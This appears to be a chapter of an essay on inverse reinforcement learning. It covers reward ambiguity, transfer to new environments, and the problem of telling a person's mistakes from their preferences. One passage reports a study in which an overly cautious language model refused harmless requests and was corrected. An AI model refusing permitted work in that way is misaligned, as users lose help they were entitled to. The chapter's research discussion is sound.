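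The "yes" in the last row of the table also requires us to know all the optimal actions in each state. People often have several equally good options and stick to one out of habit. Skalse and Abate show that if we see only the option someone picks, we may not recover even the right set of optimal policies. For example, an assistant might conclude that someone dislikes a route they would be just as happy to take as their usual one.

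With Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised people, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because optimising any compatible reward gives a policy that is also optimal for the true reward. Skalse and Abate call this good news, though it holds only if the behavioural model is exactly right. The result does not cover a changed environment, where rewards that used to have the same optimal actions can have different ones. It also does not help us find out whether the woman likes the office or the journey.

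To measure how far apart two rewards are, Skalse and Abate first remove the differences that don't affect the order of policies. One way is to apply potential shaping, using the value of each state under some fixed policy as its potential, and average over next states. If we use the policy of staying put, the true reward and the shaped reward both become 0 for staying and 8 and −9.1 for the two moves, as in the convention above. The altered reward becomes 10 and −10.9 for the moves. Skalse and Abate then scale the results to a common size and measure the distance between them, which they call a STARC metric. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards order all policies alike, and a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret in that environment, up to a constant factor.

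### Language models trained on a known reward

Researchers can train a language model on a reward they choose, try to infer that reward from the model's behaviour, and compare the inferred reward with the original.

These studies usually treat a prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. No further state follows, so the unknown function of state reduces to one number for each prompt. If training maximises reward while penalising departures from the original model π₀, then for prompt x and answer y

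R(x, y) = (1/β) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) can be anything. We can work out how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, but not whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to a different one.

Patel, Bou and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Learning from Failures* (October 2025). They trained four small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using rewards from an existing toxicity classifier. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of completions to prompts likely to provoke toxic text, one from before training and one from after. They treated the later completion as the preferred one and used an inference algorithm to search for a reward that would explain these preferences. They assumed that the reward depends only on the completion, which leaves out the unknown number for each prompt.

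The researchers compared two standard methods. The maximum-margin method requires the preferred completion to score higher by a set amount, and the maximum-entropy method makes the preferences as probable as possible. They also tested giving extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. One version used the true toxicity labels to help identify failures, and another used only the inferred reward's own scores. The table gives results for the largest model. F1 measures how well the reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, with 1 being perfect. The distance, which runs from 0 to 2, is a version of STARC that removes differences in scale and average level.

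| Training | Maximum margin: F1 | Maximum margin: distance | Maximum entropy: F1 | Maximum entropy: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.747 | 0.686 | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from scores | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.822 |

None of the inferred rewards is very close to the true one. If the scores followed a normal distribution, two unrelated rewards would be about 1.41 apart, and the best distance in the table would correspond to a correlation of about 0.8. The rewards that were best at recognising toxic text were also the furthest from the true reward. A classifier only has to separate toxic from non-toxic text, which it can do well even if it is inaccurate about how much worse one toxic comment is than another. According to the paper's text, a version in the last row has the smallest distance, but the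 table shows the opposite.

Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements on the failures shrink the set of compatible rewards, and infer that the distance from the true reward cannot grow. But the distance did grow in the last row. A smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. The algorithm assumes that the trained model's completion is always better, but occasionally that completion is the more toxic of the two, and requiring the reward to favour it excludes the true reward.

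They then used the inferred rewards to train a fresh copy of one model. It produced toxic text about 9% of the time with a standard inferred reward and 6% with a failure-aware one, compared with 4% with the true reward. A rather inaccurate reward therefore achieved most of the reduction in toxicity that the true reward did.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) dealt with the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards, as in Bayesian IRL. They split the pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the prior for the next, and the distribution narrowed with every round. A model trained on the average reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off. Training on rewards from the later rounds produced fluent, relevant text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on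 the true reward.

The training results are better evidence than the narrowing of the distribution. To keep the computation manageable, the method treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. Suppose two features, such as insults and exclamation marks, always occur together. We can then learn only the sum of their weights from the data, not how to divide it between them. But under this approximation the reported uncertainty about each weight still shrinks as data accumulate, so a narrow distribution can hide an ambiguity that no amount of similar data would remove.

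In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a closer match with larger models. They trained Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on each of five known reward models, then fitted a reward that could pick out the trained model's answer from among several answers by the original model. The fitted reward's rank correlation with the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons between answers. When they trained a new model on each fitted reward, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the model trained on the true reward 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

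A reward that gets about one comparison in seven wrong can reproduce the behaviour almost exactly. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards would fit and say they don't need the exact one. They don't need an explicit reward to copy the behaviour either. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, came slightly closer, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%.

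They wanted an explicit reward they could inspect. They broke it down into features of the text and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to known bad answers. In an overly cautious model, these included stock refusals and hedging phrases. Penalising such features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that these features affect the model's behaviour, whether or not the original reward model relied on them. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem than to discovering a new one.

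## Using an inferred reward in a new environment

One morning a fallen tree blocks the road between the woman's home and her office. If she sets out, she has to turn round and is home again an hour after leaving, so both of her actions at home now lead back to home. Her true reward is 0.1 for an hour at home and 0 for an hour on the road. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at home forever is worth 1 and setting out every hour is worth 0.

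Suppose an assistant decides for her, using the shaped reward it inferred before the tree fell. It has stored this reward as one number for each state and action, and the number for setting out from home is 9. Setting out every hour therefore seems to be worth 90, so the assistant sends her to the tree every hour, forever. The 9 came from the potential of the office, where she used to arrive, but the stored number is the same whether or not she gets there. The convention that gives staying put a reward of 0 does no better, because it gives setting out a reward of 8. Both rewards gave the right policy while the road was open.

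We could store a reward for each transition instead. The 9 would then be the reward for going from home to the office, and a failed trip would not earn it. Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards of this kind differ only by potential shaping and scaling, they imply the same choices under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. But while the road was open, setting out never led back home, so we can't infer the reward for that transition from her behaviour. Any number would fit, including 9.

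### Why a small change can be enough

The tree changed the dynamics drastically, but Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred in one environment need not be even nearly right in a very similar one. Their Theorems 52 and 53 apply to any behavioural model under which S′-redistribution leaves the policy unchanged, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised choice. If the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, some rewards that produce the same policy under the old dynamics have different optimal policies under the new ones. Whatever policy we observed, the rewards compatible with it can be as far apart as any two rewards can be. Theorems 54 and 55 extend both results to a change of discount factor, provided that the person's actions have some effect on where she goes next.

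One of their examples is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for every move that ends further right and −1 for every move that ends further left. A second gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Under both, the average reward on the slippery grid is 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour there could distinguish them. If the grid stops being slippery, all moves are straight, and the robot goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

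Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards with the STARC metric of the new environment. In this version, the distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 1 if the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Shaping and redistribution depend on the discount factor and the dynamics, so two rewards can be at distance 0 in one environment and 1 in another. The distance gives both a lower and an upper bound on regret, so if it is large, using the wrong reward to choose between policies can lead to correspondingly large regret.

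We can see how this happens by varying K, the potential of the office, which was 10 in the shaped reward. While the road is open, every value of K gives the same behaviour. The reward for setting out from home is 0.9K, so when the tree blocks the road, each futile trip has a reward of 900 if K = 1,000 and −900 if K = −1,000. The distance between these two rewards in the blocked environment is over 0.999.

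With extreme potentials, a much smaller obstacle would lead the assistant to the wrong choice. Suppose the road is open again but one trip in a hundred fails. With K = −1,000, the inferred reward is −900 for setting out, 101 for each hour spent at the office and 1,000 for going home. On a reliable road, going to the office and staying there is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9, the same as under her true reward. With the failures, it is worth about −0.1, which is less than the 1 she gets from staying at home. The assistant therefore keeps her at home, although by her true reward the trip is still worth almost 9. If only one trip in a thousand failed, K = −10,000 would lead to the same mistake.

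If the discount factor is wrong, less extreme numbers are enough to make the assistant choose the wrong plan. With K = −10, the reward is −9 for setting out, 2 for each hour at the office and 10 for going home. An assistant that plans with a discount factor of 0.8 values going to the office and staying there at −9 + 0.8 × 10 = −1 and staying at home at 0.5, so it stays at home. Under the true reward, the same two plans are worth 4 and 0.5. With a factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the same mistake would require K to be about −100. This matters in practice because researchers usually choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily, as Skalse and Abate remark.

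### What "worst case" means here

These theorems guarantee that some compatible reward is badly wrong. They do not establish how often an algorithm would return it, and they allow rewards of any size. The woman's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so few people would believe an inferred reward of 1,000 for going home. If one trip in a hundred fails, a potential of K distorts the reward for setting out by 0.009K, which is only 0.09 when K is 10. Limiting the size of rewards therefore protects against small changes in the dynamics, but it gives little protection against the fallen tree, where K = 10 was enough to send her out for ever.

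Skalse and Abate also outline a probabilistic version of their analysis. If the true reward very probably belongs to a narrow class, such as simple rewards or rewards that are mostly zero, and the algorithm searches only that class, the inferred reward is close to the true one with high probability. This holds only if behaviour distinguishes the members of the class well enough, a condition that matters in our example. Preferring rewards with more zeros would rule out the shaped reward with K = 10, which has three non-zero entries where the true reward has two. But it would not rule out the reward that sets staying put to 0, which also has two non-zero entries and sends her to the tree.

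### Watching the same person in several environments

Now suppose that the woman makes her own choices and we watch her while the tree is there. She is entropy-regularised with β = 1, as before. Since both of her actions at home lead to the same place, only their immediate rewards can influence her choice, as in the last hour before a deadline. She would again stay in 52% of the time with her true reward and set out almost every time with the shaped one. We could reject the shaped reward after watching her for a few hours, and a long record would show that K is 0. That record and her behaviour on the open road together determine her reward up to a constant.

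Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Each policy determines the reward up to an unknown function of state, so if the same reward R(s, a) lies behind the policies π₁ and π₂ in two environments, then

(1/β) log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = (1/β) log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

for every state and action. With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one unknown always remains. If the equations settle all the others, we know the reward up to that constant.

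*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. We put I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, stack these blocks for all the actions, and calculate the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. For the open and the blocked road, the matrix has four rows and its rank is 3, as required. The same approach works for any number of environments.

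Two discount factors in a single environment can also be enough. Rolland and colleagues show that this depends on how differently the actions affect the next state. We subtract each action's table of transition probabilities from that of one fixed action and stack the differences in a matrix. This matrix must have rank n − 1. Home and office also meet this condition.

This does not conflict with Theorems 52 to 55, which concern what we can infer from one policy in one environment. Which changes to the reward are harmless depends on the environment, so observing the person in a second environment lets us reject any change that would have altered their behaviour there.

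Amin and Singh ask how quickly an experimenter could learn a person's reward by designing the environments. They assume that the person chooses optimally and that the reward depends only on the state the person arrives in. The experimenter starts by pairing up the states and letting the person stay in either one or switch to the other. Each such environment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. Next, she offers a choice between staying permanently in some other state and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. She adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. Each state can have its own gamble in the same environment, so with 100 states, about 21 environments would locate every reward to within 1% of the full range.

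Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to expect this much control over anyone's environment. In their more modest setting, the experimenter can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. The simulated agent had a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. Even with the best single maze they tried, inferring the rewards using Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin and small rewards left an error of more than 5 in at least one cell. A small reward near the usual route is easy to miss because the agent passes it on the way to a larger one. Walls that lengthen the route to the best cell can make the agent stop at a cell with a smaller reward instead, and the distance at which it does so shows how the two rewards compare.

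### When more environments do not help

A second environment that hardly differs from the first may pass the rank test and still be almost useless. With the road completely blocked, we could estimate K with a standard error of 1 from about five of the woman's choices at home, if we already know her open-road policy. If only one trip in a hundred fails, K has less than a hundredth as much effect on her choices, so we would need over 10,000 times as many choices. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, reliable estimates require a well-conditioned system of equations, one in which small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer. Rolland and colleagues add that when we have to estimate the dynamics from samples, the errors can make an uninformative pair of environments appear to pass the test.

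A 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how nearly two environments share the same ambiguities. It gives conditions under which a reward inferred from two sufficiently different environments transfers approximately to others, and conditions under which a reward inferred from one environment still works when the dynamics change slightly. Any guarantee of the second kind must exclude the very large potentials that Theorem 53 allows.

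Some ambiguities remain however many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose changes depend only on its own previous value. Suppose we add 5 to the woman's reward for every hour in which it rains, wherever she is and whatever she does. Her actions don't affect the rain, so her choices stay the same whether the road is open or blocked. We can learn whether she would rather be at home than at the office when it rains, but not whether she likes rain. This matters if she is offered a job in a drier city, because the weather she lives in would then depend on her choice, and we could not infer from our observations how much that mattered to her.

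### Rewards that depend only on the state

If we can't observe a second environment, we can restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, is the best-known attempt to obtain transferable rewards this way. Like generative adversarial imitation learning, it trains a classifier, but it splits the inferred reward into a part that depends only on the state and a part with the form of potential shaping. It keeps only the first part for use in new environments.

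A reward that depends only on where the woman is could not include a bonus for setting out towards a fallen tree. Cao and colleagues generalise the earlier result by giving exact conditions for identifying such rewards. Rolland and colleagues point out that one of these conditions is the same as their test for two discount factors. If the actions lead to sufficiently different places, one policy in one environment determines a state-only reward up to a constant, assuming such a reward exists.

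That is not true of the woman, as her choices on the open road showed. We can detect the problem here, but any such reward we fitted would misrepresent her taste for staying put. People often care about how they get somewhere as well as where they end up. We can allow for this by enlarging the state, for instance to record whether the commuter has just changed trains. But each addition gives the reward more freedom, and the larger problem must also satisfy the identification condition.

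### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to know which environments are most informative. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments in which to observe an expert. The learner first goes through all of them in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that depends most on the parts of the reward that are most uncertain. With n demonstrations, the regret in the worst environment of the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

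For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term that more data cannot remove. This term depends on how strongly the best policy in that environment responds to parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. It is also proportional to the square of the largest size the reward weights can have, so this result also needs a limit on that size, and halving the limit reduces the term to a quarter.

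They tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments, using simulated experts who were entropy-regularised with a known β. After 100 demonstrations, they evaluated each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the regret in the worst of these, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Training environments all very different | Some similar, some very different |
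|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after going through the set in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Going through the set in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement in the first column came from using several environments rather than one. Selecting them carefully mattered much more when some of the environments largely repeated each other. In the last two rows, a reward inferred from one environment did worse in new ones than copying the expert's actions, which counts against the idea that rewards transfer better than policies. The copied policy probably did better because it stays close to sensible behaviour, whereas a planner given a partly arbitrary reward also pursues the arbitrary part.

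In another test the learner could choose from 100 small mazes. It needed only 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes actively to reach the same regret as it did with 100 when it went through them in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls cut the expert off from every goal. An expert who can't reach anything better wanders at random, which shows that all the cells within reach are equally good to her. We learned about the woman's taste for setting out in a similar way, by watching her when setting out could not get her to the office. These experiments are small, however, and the learner knew each environment's dynamics and exactly how its experts made mistakes.

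Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who already knows the reward and wants to convey it with little feedback. Their algorithm picks environments that rule out different wrong rewards, then picks feedback within each. The teacher can demonstrate, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or stop the agent. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most, because a demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more than demonstrations did, since comparisons can also rank paths that no expert would take. Even unlimited feedback in one environment left some ambiguity about the reward. The researchers report much lower regret in new environments with their algorithm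 than when the teacher chose the same amount of feedback uniformly. The method suits a programmer who can state the reward but wants a robot to learn it from examples, and is less help to people who could not write down what they want.

### Carrying errors from one environment to the next

Even after we choose one reward from the compatible set, we still have to estimate it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors in this estimate affect decisions in the new environment. If we infer the reward from the old environment and then treat it as known when planning in the new one, any failure to fit the old data exactly becomes an error in the reward used for planning. The paper's coupled method instead solves the equations for both environments at the same time. To a first approximation, this cancels the effect of an imperfect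 fit to the old data, but not the error from estimating the old dynamics.

They compared the two procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The new environment differed from the old one in its dynamics, its discount factor and the amount of randomness in the choices. The learner had 2,500 episodes of expert treatment from the old environment and 25,000 episodes from the new one. In the setting with the least randomness, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error in the values of states from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A doctor's choice depends on which treatment is better, and large errors in the values may leave that comparison unchanged.

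To pick one reward from the compatible set, the experiment used an anchor, which is an action whose reward the analyst fixes in advance. The anchor was leaving the patient untreated. Hao and colleagues state that they study what happens after this choice and do not try to resolve the ambiguity. Fixing the reward for staying put at 0 is the same kind of anchor. If we use it for the woman, a better estimator will bring our estimate for setting out closer to 8, but the assistant will still send her to the tree.

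### How much variation a life supplies

Strikes, price rises, illnesses and house moves all change what people's actions lead to, so each could serve as a second environment without anyone having to arrange it. This may be enough for a narrow purpose. An assistant that only books trains needs just the parts of the commuter's reward that affect which train to book, and a few years of timetable changes and cancelled services might reveal most of them.

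The theorems also require the woman's reward to stay the same while her circumstances change. This is plausible for a blocked road, but much less so for a new child or a serious illness, which may change what people want. The most informative changes are often the ones most likely to alter her reward. She also has to know about the change. If she hasn't heard about the blockage on the first morning, she may drive to the tree, and we would wrongly conclude that she enjoys the drive.

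We could instead observe different people in different circumstances, and Rolland and colleagues describe their data as coming from several experts. The method then assumes that all of them have the same reward, which the regional differences in the Google study suggest may be false even for driving. Varying the discount factor is harder still, since we would need someone whose concern for the future changes by known amounts from one occasion to another while their other tastes stay the same.

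Deliberate experiments are easier to run in laboratories and simulators than in people's lives. Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics laboratory that can change the weight of an object or a driving simulator that can change the state of the road. An experimenter could put a volunteer in such a simulator, or ask her to compare imagined journeys. But nobody could offer her Amin and Singh's gamble between the best and worst states of her life and then carry out the result. We could ask her what she would choose, but we would have to assume that she would really choose as she said.

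Cao and colleagues trace the need to infer rewards to an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People adapt their decision rules to their circumstances, so a rule estimated under one government policy will mislead us about what they would do under another. To predict that, we need to know what they are trying to achieve. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions. We could predict its effects only if we knew why investors trade.

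The problem is harder when an AI system can do more than the people it serves. Much of what people care about, such as the climate they live in or whether their country is at peace, hardly depends on what they do individually, so their ordinary choices reveal very little about how much they value it. A system able to influence these things would be acting on the part of the reward that its data left mostly undetermined.

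## Telling mistakes from preferences

So far we have mostly assumed that we know how a person's choices depend on her reward. If we know only that she makes mistakes, we also have to find out which actions were mistakes.

Suppose a man accepts a cigarette whenever a friend offers him one, but never buys any when he passes a tobacconist. He may want to quit smoking but be unable to resist a cigarette when it is offered. He may enjoy smoking, but not enough to pay for it. Or he may want cigarettes but keep forgetting to stop at the shop. An assistant acting for him should refuse the friend's cigarette if the first explanation is right, accept it if the second is, and buy a packet if the third is.

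Christiano isolates this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The problem is "easy" in that there are no practical obstacles. More data would not help, since the table already covers every environment the person could be in and every question we could ask them. Christiano still considers the problem wide open.

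The table predicts the man's choices perfectly, but an assistant that copied it would do no better than he does, because nothing in the table marks which entries are mistakes. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but these predictions are already perfect. The assistant needs a model of the man's mistakes to determine which entries to change and which to keep, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

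He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Our decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and he thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is "reproductive success", which is not the answer we were looking for. He thinks a simple model of errors is roughly right for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but he does not expect one to work for designing a city or running a company.

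### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, including all the person's biases. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and accepts any pair for which p(R) = π.

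We can combine any reward R with a planner that returns a person's observed policy π whatever the reward is. The person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward unless we assume something about the planner.

The smoker's policy is to accept a cigarette when a friend offers one and to walk past the shop. Suppose he wants to quit but takes any cigarette in front of him. The table shows this true pairing of preference and decision rule, along with four others that produce the same two actions.

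| Planner | Accept | Decline | Buy | Walk on | What an assistant would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: takes a cigarette in front of him, otherwise picks the highest reward | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Decline, walk on |
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Accept, walk on |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Decline, buy |
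| Reversed: takes a cigarette in front of him, otherwise picks the lowest reward | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Accept, buy |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent man wants nothing. The greedy man wants to do exactly what he does, so he never makes a mistake, while everything the anti-greedy man does is a mistake. The reversed pair describes someone more like an ordinary person, but one who wants to smoke and fails to buy cigarettes. Between them, these rewards favour every possible combination of the four actions.

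This ambiguity is worse than the earlier ones. When the tree blocked the road, we learned more about the woman's reward from her choices because we knew how she made mistakes. Here the policy already includes what the man would do in every environment, and all five pairs still fit it.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, if any reward is possible, every policy an assistant could follow risks at least half the largest possible regret. Let W be the largest regret that any policy could have under any permitted reward, and let R be the reward for which this happens. The worst policy under R is the best one under −R, so any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, which is W. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be W/2 or more. When the friend offers a cigarette, W is 2, since one action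 could be worth 1 and the other −1. An assistant that tosses a coin has a worst-case regret of 1, and any other rule risks more.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which may come from a reward that nobody would take seriously, such as the anti-greedy man's hatred of everything he does. We would like to give such rewards less weight, but that requires a way to judge how plausible each combination of planner and reward is.

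### Whether simplicity can decide

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are all close to the simplest possible because they add very little to the policy. One adds a reward of zero, another adds a reward that checks whether an action is the one in the policy, and the third puts minus signs in front of the second's planner and reward. Reversing the true pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

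These results depend on the programming language. In a language where the true pair is written as "0" and everything else takes a long program, the true pair would be the simplest, but the language's designer would already have to know that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list takes a short program, as it does in ordinary languages.

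They do not say exactly how short. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so an explanation 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as likely. A degenerate pair could be "among the simplest" by their definition and still be 20 bits longer than the true pair. They have therefore shown that we cannot count on simplicity to find the true pair, but not that it would lead us to a degenerate one.

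For that stronger claim, they conjecture that any split people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable split must describe biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, so choosing one split seems to require information that the policy does not contain. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without success.

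This shows that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that reproduces the smoker's behaviour may work by calculating what he wants and then how he goes wrong, though we don't know whether it does. If it does, every degenerate pair would contain the true pair inside its copy of the policy, and so would be slightly longer than the true pair.

Even if it is, the reversed pair remains a problem. It differs from the true pair by two minus signs and makes identical predictions. Simplicity therefore gives us at most a few bits of reason to prefer one to the other, and observing more of his behaviour can't give us any more. Which of the two is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest.

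Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent planner with zero reward does just as well if we also count running time, because running it takes no longer than running the policy. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but we could satisfy this by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

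Physics has a similar ambiguity. We could explain everything that has ever happened with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event in order. Physicists can test a proposed law by setting up new starting conditions and checking whether it still holds. The equivalent test for a person would be to change their reward and check whether the planner stays the same. An experimenter can try this by paying volunteers for points in a game, but she has to assume that they want the money.

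### Evidence beyond the policy

The argument also assumes that we know only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where knowing the person's reasoning would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Only four tens could beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will.

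If we could read the algorithm in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, which would suggest she wants the money. If it instead estimated the chance from Bob's manner and called when it was below a half, that would suggest she wants to lose. But both interpretations require us to know that a certain quantity in her brain represents her chance of winning, and nothing in the brain is labelled that way.

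*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) responds to the objection that, although simplicity may not distinguish the two abstract pairs, it might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who is perfectly incompetent at pursuing a bad one. Armstrong replies that these are the same physical person. In his view, a preference is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the person. It feels like a fact because we evolved machinery for understanding other people, which makes the same interpretation easy for all of us. An AI without this machinery could watch all the world's video, predict us perfectly and conclude that everyone is fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

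How much evidence from the brain can help depends on how the brain is organised. If neuroscientists found one system that predicts outcomes and another that ranks them, the reversed pair would describe the brain poorly, even though it fits the behaviour. We would still have to decide whether the smoker's craving or his resolution to stop belongs to the reward, and we might not be able to tell from a diagram of his brain.

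If we ask him what he wants, his answers are behaviour too, and they are already in Christiano's table. Under the greedy pair, he also wants to say "I wish I could stop". To treat the sentence as evidence of what he wants, we have to assume that it is more reliable than his accepting the cigarette.

### The assumptions people share

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Since their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, people must be relying on shared beliefs that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would let an algorithm learn the rest from data.

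For the smoker, we might narrow down the pairs using two assumptions that do not follow from his behaviour. If we assume that people do not systematically choose their worst option, we can reject the anti-greedy and reversed pairs. If we also assume that regret usually points to a mistake, we can prefer the true pair to the greedy one, provided he regrets each cigarette but never regrets passing the shop.

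The essay *Normative assumptions* suggests that rationality consists largely of logic and a theory of what shouldn't matter. If a buyer offers less for a product after hearing a low random number, we call that a bias. If the buyer offers less after the seller insults them privately, the essay classes the same behaviour as something between biased and rational. If the insult and the offer will both appear on television, it classes the behaviour as perfectly rational. We make these judgements because we think that people care about insults and reputations but not about random numbers.

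The essay also considers collecting people's statements about their values. People sometimes lie or deceive themselves, so we would want to filter out false statements. But if we train the filter on examples that people have labelled as lies, we rely on human judgement again, with the same possible biases. The essay suggests teaching an AI to recognise the emotions and life stories that people regard as important, and to use them to interpret what people say. The essay accepts that human values are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

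Shared assumptions seem adequate for a case like the random number, where hardly anyone would defend the behaviour. They help less when people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they might about someone who gives up a career for a religious vocation. An algorithm that learned its assumptions from one group would interpret everyone's choices according to that group's opinions.

Even if an assistant correctly separates the smoker's mistakes from his preferences and finds that he wants to stop, maximising his reward gives it a reason to take the decision away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is generally true of anyone who is not fully rational, and acknowledge that their framework does not yet represent self-determination or mental integrity.

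### Inferring biases from a short list

A more modest approach is to list a few biases that people are known to have and infer which ones affect their choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which makes rewards much more attractive when they are close. In the simplest version, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value.

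Suppose a woman is walking to lunch. A donut is worth 10 to her when she eats it and −5 one step later. A meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 at first and 8 one step later, so the café is worth more in total, 10 compared with 5. When she sets out, the donut shop is 5 steps away and the café is 7. At those distances, the donut is worth 0.95 to her and the café 1.14, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the donut shop, the donut is worth 3.33 and the café only 2.10, so she goes in and has a donut.

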